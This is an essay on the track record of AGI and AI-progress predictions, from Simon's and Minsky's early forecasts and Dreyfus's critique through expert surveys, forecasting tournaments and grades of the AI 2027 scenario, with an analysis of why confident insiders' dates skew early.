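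The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the best candidate was a geometry program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A leading researcher, W. R. Ashby, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it around AD 300. In 1960 the program's author, Herbert Gelernter, had suggested that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen. Sullivan's closest match to the prediction is from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for some 60 years. A mathematician had posed the problem, so the program did not discover the theorem it proved.

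The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. "A competent judge" had already told Simon that ILLIAC's music was interesting, but one favourable opinion isn't acceptance by critics. In a reply to Sullivan, Sandberg (1997) suggested that David Cope's program EMI might fulfil the prediction, but described it as computer-assisted composition. The prediction doesn't specify how many critics must accept the music or how much a human may help, so it is hard to say when it came true.

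The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about programs. Of the four, it came closest to coming true on time. By the late 1960s many psychologists were describing the mind as an information processor, and Sullivan found computer models influential 30 years later. But "most theories" was an exaggeration, and "qualitative statements" about programs could cover almost any theory that uses the vocabulary of computing.

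None of the four predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected at once. *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) summarised him as calling the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon never accepted this criticism. In an email reproduced in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

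He has a case if the aim was to point out what computers would eventually do, since many people in 1957 doubted they would ever do it. But the speech also gave a date, and chess took four times as long as predicted. Anyone who had planned a career or a research budget around that date would have been badly misled.

### "Substantially solved"

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book. But Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and dates this one to 1960, so its deadline was 1980.

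Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon explicitly distinguished what machines could do technologically from what would be economical for them to do. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment, but his forecast about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

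Minsky came closest to the exact claim that general intelligence is mostly solved. In 1961, aged 33, he expected that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He pointed to machines that learned and played games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting success by the mid-1990s. Few researchers in the 1990s would have agreed that the problem was substantially solved.

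In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a far more extreme forecast, that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it, wrote a rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could work on the moon for months without instructions, when it could hardly get down a straight corridor.

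Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981, so it may not be what Minsky believed in 1970. The *Life* quotation is poor evidence either way, but the sentence Minsky published in 1967 is enough to show his confidence.

Others in the field were more willing to revise their forecasts. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would begin in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was to match a small lizard. He guessed that a baby's brain would then cost many times more, and a young Newton only slightly more than a baby. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, plus or minus ten years,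 which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

McCarthy changed his mind more. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 he had stopped treating the remaining work as mainly engineering. He told a reporter that year that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this might take five to 500 years.

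The history of machine translation helps explain why. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which translated words and phrases. Progress in the first year was so fast that many researchers thought a working system was close. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed the field, explained that they were mistaken because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled the funding.

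The project had looked nearly finished because researchers counted its problems but could not weigh them by difficulty. A dictionary can list both "river bank" and "savings bank" as meanings of "bank", but choosing between them may require knowing what people do at each.

### The outsider who was right for a while

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell and Simon did some of their work, brought him in as a consultant, and he compared AI to alchemy. He found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in the field's work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

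He explained this by arguing that people process information in ways that step-by-step programs cannot. People are vaguely aware of a whole situation without checking each part, they distinguish what is essential from what is accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. He thought programs could succeed at activities that don't depend on these abilities, but that significant progress on the rest would require a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only example.

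Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus's forecasts with the Dartmouth proposal by asking which a sensible reader would have trusted at the time. Nearly everything favoured the proposal. The Dartmouth researchers had built computers and programs and knew from experience what worked. They divided the problem into parts, cited earlier results and acknowledged several difficulties. Dreyfus had no relevant expertise, contradicted the people who did, and relied mainly on his own judgement. Yet his account of the next decades was much more accurate. He correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and he identified ambiguity and context as major obstacles for programs that handle language.

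Armstrong and colleagues mention two signs in Dreyfus's favour. He knew the technical literature well, and many of his claims about human thinking were testable. Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, would have disputed the first. He accused Dreyfus of almost always getting his facts wrong, and of taking difficulties that Simon and Newell had openly reported and declaring them insurmountable for any possible program.

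Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. This objection has held up well. The smallest GPT-2 model is tiny by current standards, yet its 500 megabytes of parameters would fill the memory of about 54,000 IBM 701s. The Dartmouth proposal made a similar mistake when it ranked capacity below programming as an obstacle. Better training methods also mattered, but they would have achieved little on the computers of 1955.

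Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day but wrong about what digital computers could do. He wrote that researchers could then do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines and should think about non-digital ones. By 2014, digital computers could beat every human at chess and produce understandable translations of most texts. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed humans in three of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, all except problem solving. Dreyfus's defenders can fairly say in support of his diagnosis that neural networks learn from examples instead of following the kind of hand-written rules he attacked, but the networks still run on digital computers.

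Credentials and a careful plan were poor guides in this case, but the comparison doesn't show that outsiders are better forecasters. The predictions were chosen because they were famous, and people remember Dreyfus partly because he turned out to be right about so much. Armstrong and colleagues point out that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. They conclude only that the experts should have taken seriously the possibility that Dreyfus was right and watched whether the pattern of success and stagnation continued.

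### Writing down common sense

In the early 1980s AI had a second boom, driven by expert systems, which applied rules that engineers had collected from specialists in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. But outside their field, these programs could make mistakes no child would make.

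Expert systems lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people stay dead after they die and that a glass of water spills when it tips over. Douglas Lenat thought this knowledge was what AI was missing, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down in formal logic. He expected hand-coding to take about a decade, after which the system would have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest by itself.

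Cyc was still going when Lenat died in 2023. By common estimates, it had by then taken about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and contained about 30 million assertions. It found some commercial and government customers, but never made the transition to learning mainly by reading.

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, had already given a plausible reason, which was that Cyc couldn't acquire knowledge on its own, however many facts people entered. He was less convincing when he questioned whether facts about cats and dogs could mean anything to a computer that had never encountered an animal. Whether or not they understand what the words mean, language models trained only on text later answered many common-sense questions that Lenat's team had hoped to cover by hand.

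Lenat was right that computers needed common sense but wrong about how they could get it. Adding more assertions would never have revealed this error, because the project's researchers could always blame a failure on facts they hadn't entered yet.

### Complete designs for a mind

Around 2000, a few people outside the mainstream proposed to build general intelligence directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20 and without a degree, published a long design called *Coding a Transhuman AI* and co-founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, to build it. Unlike Simon, he had no working program to extrapolate from. He planned to analyse each subsystem of the mind until he had a complete blueprint, and he rejected the idea that enough data or computing power would produce intelligence on its own. The institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around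 2008 or 2010, depending on funding.

The institute never built the AI. Yudkowsky came to regard his writings from those years as obsolete, and in essays from 2008 he was scathing about his younger self, mainly over safety. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right, and he now thought that success on those terms could have been catastrophic. The institute turned to research on how to make such a machine safe. The approach he had rejected, with large amounts of data and computing power, produced the systems that people now compare with AGI.

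Voss, an entrepreneur, had a working prototype. He held that general intelligence consists of a limited number of components, and he listed five basic abilities:

- to remember and recognise patterns
- to relate patterns to one another
- to learn and perform actions
- to evaluate feedback in the light of goals
- to adjust its own settings

His prototype ran on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory and stored well over a million features. He planned to test it in simple two-dimensional worlds, where it would watch a building for intruders, learn the names of objects and find its way around obstacles. He acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times, but he considered it new that his system would do them without task-specific programming.

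According to Voss, no other basic abilities were needed. Language, logic and abstract thought would develop from these five, with only modest changes to a system that had reached the level of an animal. Good had assumed nearly the same thing with his lizard. Voss thought existing hardware was adequate in principle, although reaching human level would take "very substantial resources", and he gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future".

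Voss used a deliberate caricature to explain why, if the design was so promising, hardly anyone else was pursuing it. He said that 80% of all AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought the artificial kind was impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on narrow projects, and 80% of those still left had a poor conceptual framework. That leaves one researcher in 625. The argument explains why researchers might neglect a correct idea, but it would work equally well for an incorrect one.

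The technology from Voss's company later went into a business that automated telephone calls, and he continued to pursue AGI through further companies. The field meanwhile developed in nearly the opposite order. Voss had called work on language at that stage "a costly sideshow" and complained that researchers concentrated too much on backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network's parameters based on its errors. Language models owe their success to combining work on language with backpropagation.

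But Voss's list had some value. He insisted that an intelligent system must keep learning from experience, and in 2026 Hassabis still considered continual learning one of the missing abilities. Voss may have identified a real component of intelligence without knowing how to build it or how much could be done without it.

Voss considered Ben Goertzel's Novamente the project closest to his own. It combined a network in which activity spreads between related concepts with explicit structures for logic, cause and effect, and time. Voss and Shane Legg, who co-wrote this part of the essay, objected that Goertzel's team had to hard-code the high-level reasoning, which would make the system brittle like older AI. Goertzel argued in a 2006 talk that ten years might be enough for a positive singularity if people really tried. In 2008 he released much of the design as the open-source project OpenCog,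 and he has since worked on a successor. Ten years passed without AGI, but his forecast depended on a serious effort, so he could still say that nobody had made that effort.

### How the claims of the 2020s differ

In most of these cases, the researchers had correctly identified something that mattered. Heuristics, common sense, language and learning from experience all belong in any account of intelligence. They went wrong when they used one component to estimate how much work was left. Each new success made the remaining problems seem like more of the same, and nobody had a way to measure how much harder the next one would be. Later progress often came from a method the researcher had neglected or dismissed. A forecaster could therefore be roughly right that something was possible but wrong about how and when it would happen.

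The early claims also rested on little evidence. Simon and Newell had a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from one logic textbook. Soon afterwards Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, so Simon and Newell's result supported their theory less than they thought. The chess programs of the time played only a handful of recorded games, and Voss's tests took place in miniature worlds. Simon referred to "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but he had no graph of that progress, and there were hardly enough programs to make one.

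People who make such claims today have much more evidence. Language models attempt thousands of different tasks, so their successes are less likely to depend on one carefully chosen problem. Independent researchers can test successive models on the same tasks and measure how fast they improve. The basic method has also stayed much the same over several generations of models, whereas the optimists of 1957 were predicting advances of a kind no program had yet made. These substantial differences make it unreasonable to dismiss a current claim merely because Simon was wrong.

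Commercial success distinguishes today's AI from earlier systems less than it may seem. R1 saved its owner tens of millions of dollars a year, and by 1988 the same company had 40 expert systems in use, yet none of them could learn a job outside its own field. A system can be profitable if it does one thing people will pay for, which may be far from everything people can do.

A measured trend can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The number of assertions in Cyc grew into the tens of millions, one of the longest-running trends in AI, but this was a count of what people had put in. Scores on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence because they measure what a system can do, but the people who choose the tasks may have a mistaken idea of intelligence. Some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. A graph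 of chess ratings from 1957 to 1997 would have shown computers approaching and then passing the best human player, even though Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, couldn't read a newspaper.

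## How accurate have predictions about AGI been overall?

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they failed, so they are a poor sample of the field. Judging the field as a whole requires collecting every dated prediction that can be found, including forgotten ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt. Its most repeated finding, that experts predict AGI no better than laymen, came from misreading a spreadsheet column.

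### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two researchers from the Singularity Institute searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median expert's answer if it came from a survey, and he used his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

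The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert). This fits the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. There was less support for a rival theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect AI to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions came within five years of it.

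In 15 cases, the predicted date had already passed without human-level AI. These failed predictions had time horizons about as long as the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a warning that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes any that said "in a hundred years".

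### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, but did have one for how the predictor had arrived at the date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appeared on 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Sotala thought that this label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

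"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction rested only on an expert's intuition. Experts who gave an argument were therefore counted as non-experts, and laymen who relied on an expert were counted as experts, so it is not surprising that the two groups looked alike. For example, Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both groups.

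Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's field. The table also gives median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
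| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong's percentages are easy to match to the wrong groups because he put each label after its figures and left the last row unlabelled. He described AGI researchers as optimistic and similar to futurists, and the "others" as pessimistic, which fits the percentages only if each label belongs to the figures before it. The median dates also fit this arrangement, and the unlabelled row must be the total.

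So the groups' predictions do differ, in some cases by decades, but that doesn't show that any group is right. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than laymen, but it provides no evidence that they predict better. Even the original comparison measured only how far ahead the predicted dates were, not how often the predictions came true. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away survived the correction, at least outside the "others" group, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

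The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one transhumanist interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts belonged to some of the same circles, and they might have found a different pattern if they had known more people in machine learning.

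### Was the field always too optimistic?

A 1972 survey is strong evidence against the common story that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI within twenty years ever since Dartmouth. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all of them expected it to take more than twenty years, but the actual share was nearly three-quarters.

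The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys gave shorter estimates, typically 30 to 40 years. Michie's respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said 35 may have rounded up. The survey still covers far more people than the famous quotations do. Grace counts 63 respondents, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong's method counts a survey of any size as one data point.

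Fifty years from 1972 was 2022. The 27% were clearly wrong. People who chose the middle option were also wrong by OpenAI's and Hassabis's definitions. But Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the arrival of language models, so he could call the later part of their range nearly right. The 42% may still turn out to be right.

Researchers in 1972 had a reason to sound cautious, since their funding was under threat. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this partly explains why Michie and nine others, meeting in Italy that June, claimed it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work on society. The study's argument is only a mild warning against taking the survey at face value, because it isn't about dates for human-level AI.

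Muehlhauser's review of the period is consistent with the survey. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection has only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, and all of them extrapolated computing power. The expert-systems boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial products, not human-level AI. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against inflated expectations.

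Not everyone was optimistic in the early years. Claude Shannon, who co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no component had a simple, describable function. He thought such a design might be very difficult to invent. Muehlhauser adds that most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about timetables.

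A few leading researchers were far too optimistic for about fifteen years, and people still quote their predictions. Most researchers haven't always said AGI was twenty years away, so the claim that they have is a weak argument against a new prediction.

### Forecasts that have come due

Predictions of narrower events are easier to score. The website Metaculus combines people's forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with good records. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall bias in the forecasts towards fast or slow progress.

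That average hid the fact that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI. One tracked the world's biggest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations. Forecasts beat random guessing on about 70% of the questions but were clearly less accurate than Metaculus forecasts usually are.

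Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks by more in a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 questions that have resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

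These forecasters were too pessimistic about AI, but not about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were capturing in 2024. The group with the better general forecasting record underestimated AI more.

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or folding laundry. The essayist Scott Alexander scored their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had arrived early and six late, which is about what we would expect from unbiased forecasts. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came early and none late. For eight of those nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of the milestone arriving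 so soon.

The contrast is less damning than it sounds, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been overdue in 2023. But the milestones that came early do show errors in the forecasts. Three had already happened when the respondents put them in the future, including a poker program's victory over top professionals in 2019. Five more came with ChatGPT about three months after the survey ended, and the respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that respondents in both surveys gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable for an easy or a hard problem. If so, luck explains much of the 2016 survey's success. His scoring is also rough, since he counts human-level speech transcription as achieved in one table but not in another.

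A survey about AI progress in 2025 produced more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants with the results at the end of that year. The participants were mostly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
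|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

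Although the participants had very short timelines, they did not consistently overestimate what AI would do within a year. Their forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. They started from an outdated figure, but their forecasts would still have been too low if they had used the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

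### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. Its timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, according to his co-author Eli Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo had also made a detailed five-year forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast almost entirely right, though the post's author, Alexander, helped write the scenario. Two of the misses he lists, American limits on chip exports to China and an AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected.

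*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The project also marked itself down on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because it had overestimated the effect at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, it said this arguably made the grade too harsh, since the effect did grow during the year.

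The 65% is an average across categories, and it depends heavily on that choice. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The result for METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of coding tasks that models can complete, also depends on the comparison. It kept pace with a typical run of the forecasting model that matched the scenario, but grew at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

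Graders also disagree about *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Its authors credit the best model with 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what they predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the prediction remarkably close, citing 80% for the same model in August and 82% for another in September. These higher scores probably come from more generous test conditions, since Epoch AI puts the best result at the end of the year at only 80.9%.

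The authors judge most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, agents that book trips and order food appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy to get right. The authors admit, for example, that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out.

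They conclude that if progress continued at this pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. That calculation assumes the scenario is right about where progress leads and wrong only about its speed. No prediction for 2025 tested this assumption, because the part of the scenario most people doubt comes later.

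### Scoring a sceptic

Sceptics seldom write down forecasts this specific. Ruthenis (2025) is an exception. His March 2025 forum post, *A Bear Case*, argues that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. He expected the case for other views to "evaporate by this year's end", so it is fair to first score his forecast at the end of 2025.

1. He predicted that GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4, and that OpenAI would give the name to a combination of its existing products. He was largely right about how OpenAI would build it. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-5 probably continued from the same base model as GPT-4o, and that no company did a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's in 2025. But this means the year didn't test his view of what much larger models would achieve. The size of the improvement is hard to score, because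 he had dismissed benchmark gains in advance as meaningless.

2. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The best score was 40.7%, so the clearest dated forecast in the post was too optimistic. He added that it might instead take years.

3. He thought language models were still as bad at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5, and would improve slowly. On METR's measure this was wrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. It rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model he mentions, to more than four for Claude Opus 4.5, even after a later correction. He had objected that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, which is a reasonable point but doesn't explain why the figure rose.

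4. He called talk of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity greatly overstated. For 2025 he was right. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools from early in the year. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median speed-up of two times for coding, which is a real gain if their impressions are accurate, but not a tenfold one.

5. He expected models to become reliable tools for fixed tasks and to fail outside them. Agents sold as personal assistants did disappoint. Coding agents did better than this suggests, and Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. Since he also expected useful products, the revenue alone doesn't refute him.

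6. He predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would prove misleading or selective. Nobody can score this as he wrote it, because a sceptic can credit almost any success to the people who chose the problem.

7. He guessed that AGI needs a different approach and is five to 15 years away. That remains open.

There was still a case for other views at the end of the year. *AI 2027* moved its dates later, somewhat closer to Ruthenis's view, but still expected full automation of coding around 2029 or in the early 2030s. Ruthenis also wrote that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics. That exception became important four months later, when AI achieved the Olympiad result that superforecasters had thought so unlikely. The result isn't the same as solving mathematics, but Ruthenis didn't define what would count as solving it.

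Ruthenis listed results that would change his mind, but one reader complained that they were practically AGI and included no intermediate steps. Another defended him, pointing out that researchers have often mistaken success at a task such as chess for a sign of general intelligence. Both have a point. Ruthenis deserves credit for publishing claims that could embarrass him if they proved wrong, and for admitting that GPT-4.5 had slightly exceeded his expectations. But by the standard applied to *AI 2027*, his record for 2025 is mixed, and nobody could test his central claims.

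### From milestones to AGI itself

Predictions of AGI have a much worse record than predictions of benchmarks, partly because of how they are scored. Until people agree that AGI exists, every prediction that it will arrive by a given year will count as a failure when that year passes, and every prediction that it won't will count as a success, regardless of how good the reasoning was. The failures do count against people who were confident of a date that has passed, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who gives a later date for different reasons. Sceptics also deserve little credit for having been right every year so far.

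A good record of predicting milestones doesn't show whose AGI forecasts to trust either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted milestones about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on the long-term risks to humanity. Forecasters may disagree about what benchmark scores mean even if they agree on what next year's scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ by decades largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real progress.

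Forecasts of AGI are also unstable, unlike forecasts of next year's test scores. Grace asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is just a complicated task, so the date for occupations should be no later, but *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives median dates from 2016 of 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations. The date for tasks hardly moved by 2022, then fell by 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The date for occupations was still 2116.

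The newest forecasts may eventually help show how accurate AGI predictions are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about when AGI will arrive and about near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Only the near-term forecasts can be checked soon.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts, on any subject, that looked at least ten years ahead, and mostly failed to find them. The forecasters were too vague, rarely said how confident they were, and left no simple method to compare their forecasts with. For example, one group predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only do IQ tests would count.

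In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, and even their combined forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. Trends and the median of many forecasts have been useful for predicting results on a defined benchmark about a year ahead, though recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. But forecasters have no agreed measure of AGI whose trend they could extend. The record therefore supports a wide range of dates for AGI, and gives little reason to trust anyone who is sure of a narrow range or sure that AGI is decades away.

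## Why do confident insiders get it wrong?

AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do because they know more about it. But their dates could also be early because of who enters the field, whose predictions reach the public, or what a speaker gains by sounding optimistic. Unlike these factors, lack of practice at such forecasts can make an expert's dates too late as easily as too early.

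### Who enters the field and whose dates appear in print

People who think AGI is feasible soon are more likely to spend a career on it than people who think it is centuries away. AGI researchers would therefore predict earlier dates than average even if they learned nothing about timing from their work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect accounts for at most about two decades of difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and at most several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. These are upper limits because they are the full gaps between the groups' median dates, and real knowledge could explain part of each gap.

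AI Impacts argues that most of the error should lie with the optimists, because they are the smaller group. Suppose 1,000 people expect AGI in 40 years on average, and the 50 most optimistic, who average 20 years, become AGI researchers. The other 950 now average 41 years. Only one year of the 21-year gap between the groups comes from the change in everyone else's average. The example assumes that the original 1,000 were right on average, which nobody can check.

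Optimists also make a disproportionate share of the predictions, without which selection wouldn't distort the public picture. Of 41 statements made since 2000 that AI Impacts sorted by type of speaker, 29 came from AI and AGI researchers. AGI researchers alone made 13, though they were then a tiny part of the field.

Early dates are also more likely to get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that authors want to be interesting, and that people who expect AGI within ten years have more reason to warn others than people who expect it in a hundred. In its example, ten people each write a book about 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will probably leave it out. A reader who collected the predictions would find a median in the 2020s, although the true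 median is 2050.

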